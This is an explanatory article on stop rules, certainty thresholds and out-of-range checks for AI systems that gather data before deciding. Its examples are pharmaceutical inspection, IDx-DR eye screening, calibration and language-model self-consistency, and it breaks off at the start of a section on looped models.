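# When an AI system should stop gathering data: certainty thresholds, out-of-specification results and handover to people

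## The data-gathering loop and its possible endings

An acquisition loop is a cycle in which an AI system takes new data about a case, updates its answer and its estimate of how sure it is, and decides whether to repeat the cycle. A symptom checker that asks a patient one more question works this way, and so does a factory camera that photographs a doubtful part twice. The loop is appealing because easy cases end after a reading or two and only the hard ones take extra effort.

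A system can nearly always take one more reading, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Without one, it can continue until a chance run of readings pushes it past the certainty threshold, or it can fail to finish at all.

The certainty score is the number the system computes for how sure it is of its current output. The certainty level is the value that score must reach before anyone may use the output. The stop rule determines after each round whether the system accepts, rejects, continues or hands the case to a person. Both the certainty level and the stop rule are fixed in advance. The collection limit caps the number of rounds, the money or the time that one case may take.

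### A question from medicine manufacturing

Medicine makers work under a family of "good practice" rules known as GxP, where the x stands for the field. GMP, for example, is good manufacturing practice, and other rules cover areas such as pharmacovigilance, the tracking of side effects. *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, from the industry body the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), lists makers of pharmaceuticals, biologics, advanced therapies and medical devices among the regulated companies. Before such a company lets a computer system influence its product, it has to validate the system by documenting evidence that it does its job. An AI sub-system is the part of a larger computerised process in which a trained model produces an output that the process acts on. Validating a sub-system that itself determines how much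 data to collect is much less familiar than validating software with fixed steps.

*AI Maturity Model for GxP Application* (Erdmann, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) proposes sorting such systems on two scales. "Control design" runs from 1 to 5 and describes how far the system takes over the checks that protect the product and the patient. "Autonomy" runs from 0 to 5 and describes how far the system updates its own model. A system's position on both scales determines how much validation it needs. The paper's four authors came from Deloitte, Körber Pharma Software, Thescon and Novartis, according to CHEManager's excerpt of the same title (2022).

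The terms have since changed. *The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026) describes nearly the same five control stages but calls them autonomy stages, following ISPE's newer guide to AI. Self-updating is now called "adaptiveness".

| Control stage | What the system does | Example in Stockton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs alongside the normal process and decides nothing | None |
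| 2 | Produces outputs that a person must approve one by one | Analysis of radiology images |
| 3 | Acts by itself, while a person can interrupt or override it | Drafting of validation documents by a language model |
| 4 | Acts by itself and checks itself, calling a person when something is out of range | Automated visual inspection of injectable medicines |
| 5 | Acts by itself and corrects itself | None |

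Stage 4 depends on a "confidence area", a term from the 2022 article. The system compares its inputs and outputs with the range of its historical data. If the input is clearly outside that range, the system stops and asks the operator. If the output has low confidence, the system should request retraining on new data.

That second instruction is odd because retraining may help with next month's batches but leaves the batch on the line today without a decision.

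A stage 5 system also acts on uncertainty in its outputs. It changes the weighting of its variables, or it corrects itself "by acquiring new data to generate outputs with a defined value of certainty". As described, this data-gathering loop ends only when the output reaches that certainty. Erdmann and colleagues set no maximum number of rounds and provide no outcome for a case that never becomes certain. The shorter 2026 restatement mentions control and self-correction but drops the reference to acquiring data.

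### What runs in factories now

Pharmaceutical production now has AI at stage 4, although Erdmann and colleagues knew of no system there at stage 4 or 5 in 2022. Their statement about stage 4 may already have been doubtful when they wrote it. *Amgen Invests in AI-Assisted Packaging Inspection* (Sperber, 2021) reported that the biotechnology company Amgen had fitted AI to a syringe inspection machine at its plant in Juncos, Puerto Rico. The supplier, Syntegon, described it as the first fully validated AI visual inspection system. Conventional vision software often mistook harmless air bubbles near the syringe's rubber stopper for foreign particles. According to Syntegon, the AI raised particle detection by 70 percent and cut false detections by 60 percent, on average, at one inspection station.

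Neither account mentions whether the Amgen system checks its own inputs and calls an operator when they look wrong. That ability separates stage 4 from plain automation, so the system is only a possible counterexample. The 2026 articles are more definite. Stockton and colleagues place highly automated AI inspection at stage 4, and Müller, Keine and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic AI-Enabled Computerized Systems for GMP Usage*, report that the industry already uses higher levels of autonomy, again with visual inspection as the example. Erdmann co-wrote the second article.

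Stage 5 is another matter. The nearest published cases are systems that adjust a manufacturing process while it runs:

- Müller and colleagues describe a plastic-syringe line where models learn from live machine data and propose new settings. Inside previously validated limits, the software can either ask a person or write the settings straight to the machine controller. Output rose by 5 percent and its variation fell by 30 percent. The existing inspection of every syringe stayed in place, so the AI did not decide which syringes were good.
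- Processing Magazine's *PIPAC consortium validates continuous manufacturing platform for pharmaceutical ingredients* covers a pilot in which an AI controller adjusted the continuous production of fentanyl. The consortium presents the pilot as a foundation for future GMP systems.
- The developers of a bioreactor control platform told Bioprocess Online (2025) that their current version was "non-GMP".

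All three correct the process. None of the descriptions includes a system that keeps collecting evidence about an item until its certainty reaches a set level. Even conventional process models are uncommon in approved medicines. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications* that US Food and Drug Administration officials counted at least 15 approved applications with such models, from eight companies, between 2012 and 2025. Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official, called that progress "but still an outlier".

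A modest version of stage 5 would need no new technology, though. A camera with a fixed model and permission to take a second photograph already has a data-gathering loop, but it lacks a sound rule for ending it.

### A batch of tablets

Suppose a camera system inspects tablets. It draws them one at a time from a large batch, photographs each and classes it as sound or defective. When a photograph leaves the class in doubt, the system may photograph the same tablet again. In the end it must accept the batch, reject it or hand it over to a person. One defective tablet in a hundred is acceptable, and five in a hundred is not. Between those figures lies a grey zone in which neither decision would be a serious mistake. (The example is invented, and so are its numbers.)

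If the camera never errs, the first 20 tablets from a batch with a 5 percent defect rate will all be sound with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A system that stopped there and accepted the batch would let through more than a third of batches with this unacceptable defect rate.

Requiring 60 sound tablets in a row lowers that figure to 0.95⁶⁰, about 5 percent, but it also rejects nearly half of the batches at the acceptable rate of one defective tablet in a hundred. Such a batch has only about a 55 percent chance (0.99⁶⁰) of producing 60 sound tablets in a row. The system therefore has to tolerate an occasional defect and keep drawing, and someone has to decide for how long.

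### Three meanings of "new data"

The phrase "acquiring new data" hides three quite different activities, and a stop rule that suits one can be wrong for another.

The simplest is another reading of the same item. A second photograph helps when glare or blur spoiled the first, because the glare will probably fall differently the next time. It does little about a harmless speckle that the model takes for a crack, since the speckle will be in every photograph. Feeding the same image to the model again may add nothing whatever. In a deterministic model, identical inputs give identical outputs, and the draft European rules on AI in medicine manufacturing, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, would allow only such models in critical applications. (PIC/S is the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme, which consulted on the draft together with the European Commission.)

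What counts as "the same item" depends on the decision. Another photograph of a tablet is another reading when the system is deciding whether that tablet is sound, but when it is deciding whether the batch is acceptable, the item is the batch and another reading means another tablet. A hundred photographs of one tablet are a sample of one from the batch, so a system that counted them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence would become very confident about the batch with almost no evidence.

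The system can also gather a different kind of evidence, which may reveal what repeating the same measurement cannot. It could weigh the tablet, send it for a chemical test or ask the operator whether the coating changed that morning. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari recalls a client's system for grading manufacturing incidents by risk. It read the written description, asked the person who had raised the incident a few questions and then proposed a grade. The answers could contain facts that the model would not have found by rereading the description. However, a weight and a photograph are not measured on the same scale, so the system needs some tested way to combine them into a single certainty score.

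Finally, new data can be used to retrain the model. On their syringe line, Müller and colleagues keep this use separate from the others by sending fresh machine data into two parallel pipelines. One feeds the data to the most recent qualified model, which returns a recommendation, and the other retrains the models. They note that the retraining pipeline is new, since companies in GMP settings typically freeze the design before use.

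The distinction between gathering data and self-modification matters for stopping because certainty scores are comparable between rounds only if the same model computed them. Suppose the score for a batch climbs from 0.90 to 0.96 between the fourth round and the fifth. If the model is frozen, meaning its parameters do not change in use, as in the tablet camera, the rise comes from the new tablet examined in the fifth round. If the system also retrained itself between rounds, the rise may come from the new tablet or from the new parameters, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. Erdmann and colleagues put both activities into stage 5, but a company can use a system that gathers data without modifying itself, and draft Annex 22 would keep models that learn during use out of critical applications anyway.

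### The loop, step by step

For the tablets, one round goes like this:

1. The system draws a tablet and photographs it.
2. It checks whether the photograph is in range, meaning that it resembles the data for which the system's makers tested it. A photograph that is out of range gets no class and no score.
3. The model classes the tablet and computes a certainty score for that class. If the score is too low, the system may take another photograph, up to a fixed number. A tablet that stays doubtful goes into the record as undecided. Dropping it quietly could make the batch look better than it is, since damaged tablets may well be among the hard ones to class.
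4. The system updates its tally of tablets and computes a certainty score for the batch.
5. The stop rule compares that score with the certainty level, and the number of tablets with the collection limit. The system then either ends the case or goes back to the first step.

Two of the loop's possible endings are desirable. The system accepts the batch when the evidence for an acceptable defect rate reaches the required certainty level, and rejects it when the evidence for an unacceptable rate does. The levels for accepting and rejecting can differ, because releasing a bad batch and destroying a good one harm different people in different ways.

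The third ending is for the system to hand the batch over as undecided, either because it has reached its collection limit without reaching either certainty level or because it has encountered tablets it cannot judge. Under the PIC/S draft, companies should consider a similar outcome for single classifications, with the model flagging a result as "undecided" when the confidence score is very low. Pharmaceutical Online points out that the threshold therefore determines which cases reach a person. The PIC/S text was still a consultation draft in November 2026, and its wording may change.

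"Undecided" describes only the state of the evidence. A plant that rejects undecided batches will destroy good medicine. Accepting them because the camera found nothing definite means that batches pass just because data collection reached its limit.

The fourth ending is to halt the whole system. This suits a fault that affects every batch, such as a failing lamp, because handing today's batch to a person does nothing for tomorrow's. A strange tablet is a problem with only one batch. Draft Annex 22 gives lighting as its example of a change that routine performance monitoring should detect. Under the stage 4 rule of 2022, the system stops whenever the input is clearly out of range. The rule does not distinguish a strange tablet from a failing lamp, though in practice they need different people to deal with them.

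Production can continue during a halt. For self-updating systems that leave their specification, Müller and colleagues suggest switching to a stable model without the self-updating part, or letting rule-based software take over while staff look for the cause. The tablet plant could go back to conventional vision software or inspection by hand. A person should also decide what to do with the half-inspected batch and any batch that the system judged after the lamp began to fail.

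## Checking that an input can be judged at all

In the tablet loop, a photograph that is out of range gets no class and no certainty score. The range check has to come first because the certainty score cannot replace it. The score reflects how much more strongly the model favours its top answer over the alternatives, and that gap can be large even when every available answer is wrong. If a stray tablet of another product lands on the line, a model with only two classes will still classify it as sound or defective, perhaps with 99 percent confidence. More photographs of the stray will probably give the same answer, so the loop would end quickly with a meaningless result.

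### High confidence far from the data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that a common kind of neural network, built with rectified linear units (ReLUs), almost always gives high-confidence answers far from its training data. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the network's raw score for each class changes in straight lines with occasional kinks.

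Take an input and multiply all its values by a growing number t. Eventually there are no more kinks, and the raw score for class c is simply

z_c = a_c·t + b_c

where a_c and b_c are constants. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, the gap between the leading class and the rest now grows with t. The usual formula for turning raw scores into confidences, the softmax, divides exp(z_c) by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent confidence, a gap of 5 gives 99.3 percent and a gap of 10 gives 99.995 percent. Confidence therefore approaches 100 percent as the input moves away from anything in the training data.

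Some methods partly correct overconfidence on inputs far from the training data. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on such inputs and found this surprisingly effective for images. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class meaning "none of these". Its raw score uses the squares of the network's internal features, with positive weights, while the ordinary classes use the features themselves. Far enough from the training data, the squared terms grow large enough to give the extra class the highest score.

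That guarantee applies to inputs very far from the training data. A stray tablet is about the same size and brightness as the right one, so it may lie close to that data even though it is the wrong tablet. The system therefore needs a separate measure of how unusual an input is.

### Range limits

The simplest check sets a lower and an upper limit for each measured quantity x_j:

a_j ≤ x_j ≤ b_j for every j

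Erdmann and colleagues propose a check of this kind, the "confidence area". They make input monitoring a minimum requirement for any system that learned from data, and draft Annex 22 has a similar provision. But their article does not define "clearly outside", so each company must choose its own limits.

Limits are easy to explain and audit, but each added limit can reject more normal tablets. If 20 independent limits each reject 1 percent of normal tablets, together they reject about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰). Separate limits also miss unusual combinations of measurements. Suppose heavy tablets are usually thick, and the plant sets its limits for weight and thickness at three standard deviations from the average. A tablet that is two standard deviations above average in weight and two below in thickness passes both limits, although almost no normal tablet has that combination.

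### Distance from the reference data

The Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, takes such relationships into account. Its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the list of measurements for the new item, μ is the list of averages in the reference data and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how the quantities vary together. For two quantities u and v, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation ρ, the formula becomes

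D² = (u² − 2ρuv + v²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation between weight and thickness is 0.9. A tablet that is two standard deviations too heavy and two too thick has D² = 0.8/0.19, or about 4.2. The heavy but thin tablet has D² = 15.2/0.19 = 80. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, an ordinary tablet exceeds a given D² with probability exp(−D²/2). That probability is 12 percent for the first tablet's D² and practically zero for the second's.

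For photographs, developers usually apply the formula to features from a late layer of the network, since individual pixels mean little on their own. The formula assumes that the reference data form a single rounded cluster. If a plant makes white tablets and yellow tablets, their average color is a pale yellow that the plant never produces, but a tablet of that shade would still score as perfectly typical.

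### A rank among reference items

The conformal p-value needs no assumption about the shape of the cloud. It ranks the new item's strangeness among that of n reference items. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the standard formula for scores where low means strange. For a distance, where high means strange, the inequality turns round:

p = (1 + number of reference items at least as strange as the new one) / (n + 1)

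Suppose a plant has 19 reference tablets, and the new tablet's distance is 3.1. Only one reference tablet, at 3.6, is at least as far out, so p = (1 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.10.

If the new tablet is normal, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 2 in 20 chance of being among the two strangest. A system that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.10 or less will therefore give false alarms for 10 percent of normal tablets. With 19 reference tablets, the smallest possible p is 1/20, so a 1 percent false-alarm rate requires at least 99.

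The reference items and the new item must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. They are not exchangeable if the coating changed after the reference tablets were made. The plant must also build the strangeness score without using the reference items. If it calculates μ and Σ from the same 19 tablets, those tablets will look less strange than they should, and false alarms will increase.

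The 10 percent false-alarm rate is also only an average over all the reference sets the plant might have drawn. With 19 tablets, about one set in twelve gives an actual rate above 20 percent. With 999 tablets and a threshold of 1 percent, the actual rate will usually lie between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops a version of the method whose guarantee holds for the particular reference set the plant has drawn. It also gives an upper bound on the false-alarm rate of any detector at any threshold, which is useful for a plant that has already bought a detector.

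Small false-alarm rates accumulate over a batch. At 1 percent per tablet, a normal batch of 60 has a 45 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Handing over the whole batch each time would be wasteful, so the plant could send each flagged tablet to a person and stop the batch at three flagged tablets, which happens in about 2 percent of normal batches.

None of this determines how many strange items the system catches. A distance based on weight and thickness cannot detect a wrong imprint, however carefully the plant sets its threshold.

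### When to take another photograph

An input may look unfamiliar because of the photograph or because of the tablet. Retaking the photograph may fix blur or glare, but it won't help if the tablet is from another product, so in that case the system should stop and call a person.

A blurred photograph of a normal tablet also gets a high strangeness score, because the reference photographs are sharp. It therefore makes sense to check image quality before strangeness. If a sharp photograph still looks strange, the tablet is probably the reason.

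Retakes are risky for unfamiliar items because each one gives the check another chance to miss the item. Suppose the check for unfamiliar items misses a certain foreign tablet in one photograph out of five, depending on the lighting. If the system may take three photographs and accepts the first that passes, the chance of a miss rises from 20 to 49 percent (1 − 0.8³), assuming that the photographs fail independently. With six photographs it is 74 percent. The number of retakes should therefore have a fixed limit, even when the reason for them is blur.

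The camera may also be at fault. IDx Technologies' *IDx-DR Warnings and Indications* (2019), the European instructions for an eye-screening system, give a simple test for a dirty lens. A spot that appears at the same place in different pictures is not in the eye. Similarly, in the tablet plant, a flaw at the same position on successive tablets is a reason to halt the whole system.

### Eye screening for diabetes

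IDx-DR, a system that looks for diabetic eye damage in photographs, puts much of this into practice, with range limits, an image-quality check and rules for retakes. Its published descriptions mention no separate check for unfamiliar eyes. The damage, called diabetic retinopathy, affects the retina at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent blindness. Ordinary clinic staff take the photographs. In 2018 the system, now called LumineticsCore, became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised in any field of medicine.

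The first check is against range limits, some of which apply to the patient. Digital Diagnostics' US instructions, *Indications for Use*, restrict the system to people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. They exclude, among others, people who are pregnant, report blurred vision or have had laser treatment of the retina. Staff may use only one model of camera. The European instructions also set a minimum image size of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels.

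The next check is image quality. The operator takes four photographs, two of each eye. Within seconds, a separate algorithm checks whether they show the right area of the retina and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If they fail, it reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, so the operator knows what to change. The diagnostic algorithm runs only on images that pass.

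If the images fail the quality check, the software reports "Exam Quality Insufficient". The operator can try again straight away or first dilate the patient's pupils with eye drops, which lets more light reach the retina. A second message, "Exam Analysis Failed", means the software could not analyse the images. IDx Technologies instructs clinics to refer the patient to an eye specialist if either message persists after the full imaging protocol and troubleshooting.

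The FDA's summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, likewise requires that a patient without a result be retested immediately or referred. It warns that a patient whose images remain unreadable after dilation may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract. Eyenuk's *EyeArt System Quick Reference Guide* (2021), for a competing system, also calls for new photographs after an "ungradable" result, with drops beforehand if necessary and possible.

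### How much the retakes helped

In the trial behind the FDA's decision, the operator could make three attempts without dilating drops and three more after dilation (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). If the sixth failed, the result was "insufficient quality". Of 852 patients with a completed expert grading for comparison, 819 (96.1 percent) eventually got a diagnostic result and 33 did not.

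What happened at each attempt can be estimated from the published retry percentages, assuming that they refer to the 819 patients with a result and that the other 33 used all six attempts.

| Attempt | Patients still without a result | Succeeded at this attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 852 | 530 | 62% |
| 2 | 322 | 70 | 22% |
| 3 | 252 | 26 | 10% |
| 4 (first after drops) | 226 | 161 | 71% |
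| 5 | 65 | 28 | 43% |
| 6 | 37 | 4 | 11% |

The third attempt helped only one patient in ten, but the fourth, made after eye drops, helped seven in ten. Success rates fall within each set of three attempts partly because the easy eyes succeed first and the difficult ones remain, but this cannot explain the jump after the drops. For the tablet camera, this suggests changing the lighting or angle after a second or third failure, before the system tries again.

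Of the 33 patients whose images were unreadable, ten (30 percent) had more than mild retinopathy, compared with 24 percent of those with a result. (The FDA summary counts 38 such patients in some places, which would make the share 26 percent.) With so few patients, the difference may be due to chance. But if clinics had treated "insufficient quality" as "no disease found", they would have missed these ten cases in addition to the 25 that the system missed among readable images.

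### Unreadable images in ordinary clinics

Recent field studies report very different rates of failure. The highest combined rate comes from a German diabetes hospital that allowed no retakes after a rejected image and no pupil-dilating drops. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports on 875 patients whom the hospital enrolled in 2020 and 2021. The software rejected the images of 26.1 percent, and staff could not get a full set of images for another 10.5 percent. The remaining 63.4 percent got a result, very close to the 62 percent who got one at the first attempt in the original trial. The match is partly luck, since the patients were quite different, but it suggests that retakes and drops account for much of the gap between the hospital's figure and the trial's final 96.1 percent.

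The hospital also used the system more broadly than the US instructions allow. It excluded only patients who declined, so the patients ranged in age from 8 to 92 and included people who had had laser treatment. It photographed some of them with a second model of camera. The system could diagnose only 32 percent of patients whose pupils were under 3 millimetres wide, and it rejected about 60 percent of those with a documented cataract.

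Practice also affected how many images were unreadable. A medical student's share fell from 46.9 percent on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 18.8 percent after a break of more than six months.

The results were better where staff could use drops. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports on 202 patients at an Ontario clinic that used EyeArt. Only 13 (6.4 percent) could not complete the examination, and the clinic referred all of them to an ophthalmologist. Three patients needed drops. Johns Hopkins Medicine also refers patients after a result that gives no diagnosis, according to *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026).

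The rate can also change within a single programme. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes one where unreadable cases rose from 12.2 percent in 2019 to 20.9 percent in 2021, then fell to 7 percent in 2023. The share with possible disease stayed fairly steady, but the share of screenings that led to an in-person examination rose from a low of 2.58 percent to 9.29 percent in 2021. A plant should therefore track how often its system rejects inputs, because a sudden rise may indicate a fault and somebody has to deal with the rejected cases.

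### What the checks miss

A low rejection rate can mean that the check is missing unreadable inputs. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports a field test at a community health centre in India in which human graders found 50 of 686 eyes unreadable. The AI rejected only four of those 50, and none of the 21 that had cataracts. Its 99.5 percent readability rate is higher than the 96.1 percent in the original IDx-DR trial, but mostly reflects its failure to reject unreadable eyes.

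Other checks are too strict. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* covers 4,537 patients at 45 sites. The algorithm found 20.9 percent of the images unreadable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1 percent for the human graders. In the German hospital, IDx-DR rejected some images that ophthalmologists could read (5.1 percent of all available images) and accepted some that they could not (2.8 percent). An unnecessary rejection means a specialist visit for the patient, while an unjustified acceptance can send a patient home with a result based on an unreadable image.

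All these figures concern image quality. Detecting an unfamiliar item in a good image is a different task, and the original trial provides limited evidence about it. Expert graders noticed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 patients with readable images, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. It also gave a negative result to 13 of the 26 patients with other changes that can indicate macular degeneration. These results were not errors, since the system looks only for diabetic retinopathy and the instructions warn that it does not detect other diseases. But the images had passed the quality check, and nothing in the output indicated that the eyes were unusual.

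Similarly, a tablet camera with an excellent focus check could accept a sharp photograph of the wrong product. To find out how often that happens, the plant would have to deliberately put foreign tablets on the line and count how many the strangeness check catches.

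## What the certainty score measures

A photograph that passes the range check still needs a certainty score. Developers can choose from several types of score, and the meaning of a high score depends on the type they choose.

| Score | What a high value means | How the answer can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Class probability | The model strongly favours one class over the others on its list | The right class is missing from the list, or the model relies on a misleading feature |
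| Bayesian posterior | The evidence and the starting assumptions together favour one hypothesis | The starting assumptions are wrong, or the system counts the same evidence twice |
| Narrow interval | More data of the same kind would barely move the estimate | Every reading contains the same error |
| Agreement among repeated outputs | The model would probably give the same answer again | The model makes the same mistake each time |
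| Stated confidence | A language model wrote a high number when asked how sure it was | The number may have little to do with how often the model is right |

### Scores for a whole batch

The class probability, which the softmax produces, concerns a single photograph. For the batch, the system can compute a Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a hypothesis after combining the evidence with a starting probability, the prior. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that a batch has a defect rate of either 1 percent (good) or 5 percent (bad). If π is the prior probability that the batch is good, then after 20 sound tablets

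P(good) = π·0.99²⁰ / (π·0.99²⁰ + (1 − π)·0.95²⁰)

A plant that starts with a prior of 50 percent that the batch is good would be about 70 percent certain after drawing the 20 tablets. A plant whose records show nine good batches in ten would start from 90 percent, and the same 20 tablets would raise that to 95 percent. If the required certainty level is 95 percent, the second plant can accept the batch while the first has to keep drawing tablets. A plant therefore has to set and justify the prior as carefully as the certainty level.

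The system could instead estimate the defect rate and stop when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough. With 10 defects in 200 tablets, a 95 percent interval runs from about 2.4 to 9 percent. With 50 in 1,000, it runs from about 3.7 to 6.5 percent. The second interval is much narrower, but the estimated defect rate is 5 percent in both cases, so the stop rule has to compare the interval's ends with the acceptable and unacceptable rates. A narrow interval also doesn't rule out a constant error. If the camera misses half of all defects, the interval will narrow around half the true rate.

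### Calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate. Of all the answers with a score of 90 percent, for example, 90 percent should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts answers into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

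ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number, acc_m is the share correct and conf_m is the average score. An invented test of the tablet camera on 1,000 photographs might look like this:

| Score | Photographs | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.80 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.80–0.95 | 300 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
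| 0.95–1.00 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | | 0.052 |

If the plant sets its certainty level at 0.95, only the last bin matters. In that bin, the camera is wrong 8 percent of the time instead of the expected 2 percent, which is easy to overlook when the overall ECE is about 5 percent.

A score can have a low ECE and still be useless for deciding which tablets to examine again. For example, a model that gave every photograph a score of 85 percent, and was right on 85 percent of them, would have an ECE of zero, but its score would be the same for every tablet.

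### Agreement among repeated outputs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers often sample several answers, take the most common one and use the share that agree with it as a certainty score. This score measures how consistent the answers are, not whether they are correct. A camera system that inspects tablets could misclassify a harmless speckle as a crack in every sample. A deterministic model always gives the same answer for the same photograph, so it would score 100% even when it was wrong.

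Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computing course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the largest model reached at least 80 percent agreement in 77 percent of its runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those runs. In a smaller check on 48 questions, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached that level of agreement on 88 percent of questions, and the majority answer was wrong on 36 percent of those.

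Some of the agreement had little to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini fell from 50 to 29 percent, though this estimate is rough because it comes from only 48 questions. Asking a second company's model is not a fully independent check either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, while about five matches would be expected by chance.

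Agreement is still useful for deciding when more samples will not help, even if the majority answer is wrong. In a simulation, Ding found that stopping at a consensus needed about 20 samples on average instead of 50, with no increase in errors. The majority answer was wrong on 60 percent of questions whether sampling stopped early or ran to 50.

Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can make agreement even harder to interpret. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched this mode on and off in two sizes of the Qwen3 model, leaving their parameters unchanged, and tested both on five sets of questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, the probability rose from 65 to 77 percent. Reasoning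 made the models wrong less often, but the remaining errors were easier to mistake for consensus.

### Answers before sufficient evidence

In an acquisition loop, the score should reflect whether the system has enough evidence. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* that confidence in the current answer is a poor substitute. Their test, MedEVM, has 1,050 diagnostic cases from published medical reports. In each case, the model gets ten candidate diagnoses and then one finding per turn, about 26 in all. After each finding, it either waits or submits a diagnosis, which ends the case.

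Each case is annotated with the point where the findings first rule out all nine wrong candidates, on average around the 21st finding. Three language models independently marked this point, and the team kept only cases where all three agreed. A fourth model then checked it. Five researchers with medical backgrounds reviewed a random sample of 200 cases and judged 94 percent of them to be accurately annotated.

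Feng and colleagues tested nine models, seven of them also in reasoning mode. The table shows how often each submitted a diagnosis before the annotated point. The last column comes from a separate experiment without reasoning mode and gives the gain in accuracy when the researchers made the models wait.

| Model | Early without reasoning | Early with reasoning | Gain from waiting, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
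| Qwen3-8B | 99.1% | 99.7% | 44.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.6% | 99.7% | 38.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 99.6% | 10.5 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 49.7% | 99.6% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41.0% | 94.9% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.6% | 94.1% | 13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.6% | 97.3% | 7.9 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8% | Not tested | 5.3 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 17.0% | Not tested | 5.3 points |

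With reasoning on, all seven models submitted early in at least 94 percent of cases. DeepSeek's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5 to 28.5 percent. Accuracy also fell for every other model except the smallest Qwen, which almost always submitted early even without reasoning. Calibration worsened in all seven. Small annotation errors cannot explain the early submissions, because the reasoning models were still early in 85.5 to 98.4 percent of cases when a submission up to two turns early was counted as on time.

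The models were often capable of better results. In the runs without reasoning that reached the annotated point, they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 70 to 86 percent. To measure how much early submission reduced accuracy, the researchers reran the cases that each model had first submitted early. They blocked submissions before the annotated point and let the model choose when to submit from then on. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. The gains over all cases are smaller because some models rarely submitted early. A real system could not use this rule because nobody would have marked the point in advance.

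DeepSeek and the two Kimi models also had the opposite problem. When run without reasoning, they submitted no diagnosis in about 31 to 37 percent of cases, although the full evidence was sufficient. In a factory, all of those cases would go to people.

Shuffling the findings that came before the annotated point also changed the final outcome in 29.0 to 52.9 percent of comparisons. Part of this is unavoidable, because a model that stops early sees different findings if the order changes. But for eight of the nine models, outcomes still differed in 6.2 to 20.6 percent of comparisons when both runs reached the annotated point and so had seen the same findings. The ninth model, Qwen3-8B, rarely got that far. At that point, the two runs gave the candidate diagnoses nearly identical probabilities. Order does not affect a Bayesian posterior for the tablet batch, because multiplying the same probabilities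 in a different order gives the same product.

Feng and colleagues also tried a rule that does not need the annotated point. Before the system can submit a diagnosis, a second call to the same model must explain which findings favour that diagnosis over the alternatives and quote them from the patient's record. Software then checks the quotations against the record. The system also uses a reference collection of findings that distinguish similar diseases. In a separate test of five models, the rule and the collection together raised accuracy by 12.0 to 51.1 points. On a sample of 200 cases, removing the second call lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 9.0 points and removing the reference collection lowered it by 9.0 to 14.5, so much of the benefit came from the knowledge in the collection.

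### Confidence can rise without new data

Extra rounds can also raise confidence when they add no evidence. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) studied a looped model, which passes its internal results through the same layers up to eight times before it gives an answer. The input stays the same, so each loop adds computation but no data. They read the model's probabilities after every loop on 10,027 test questions.

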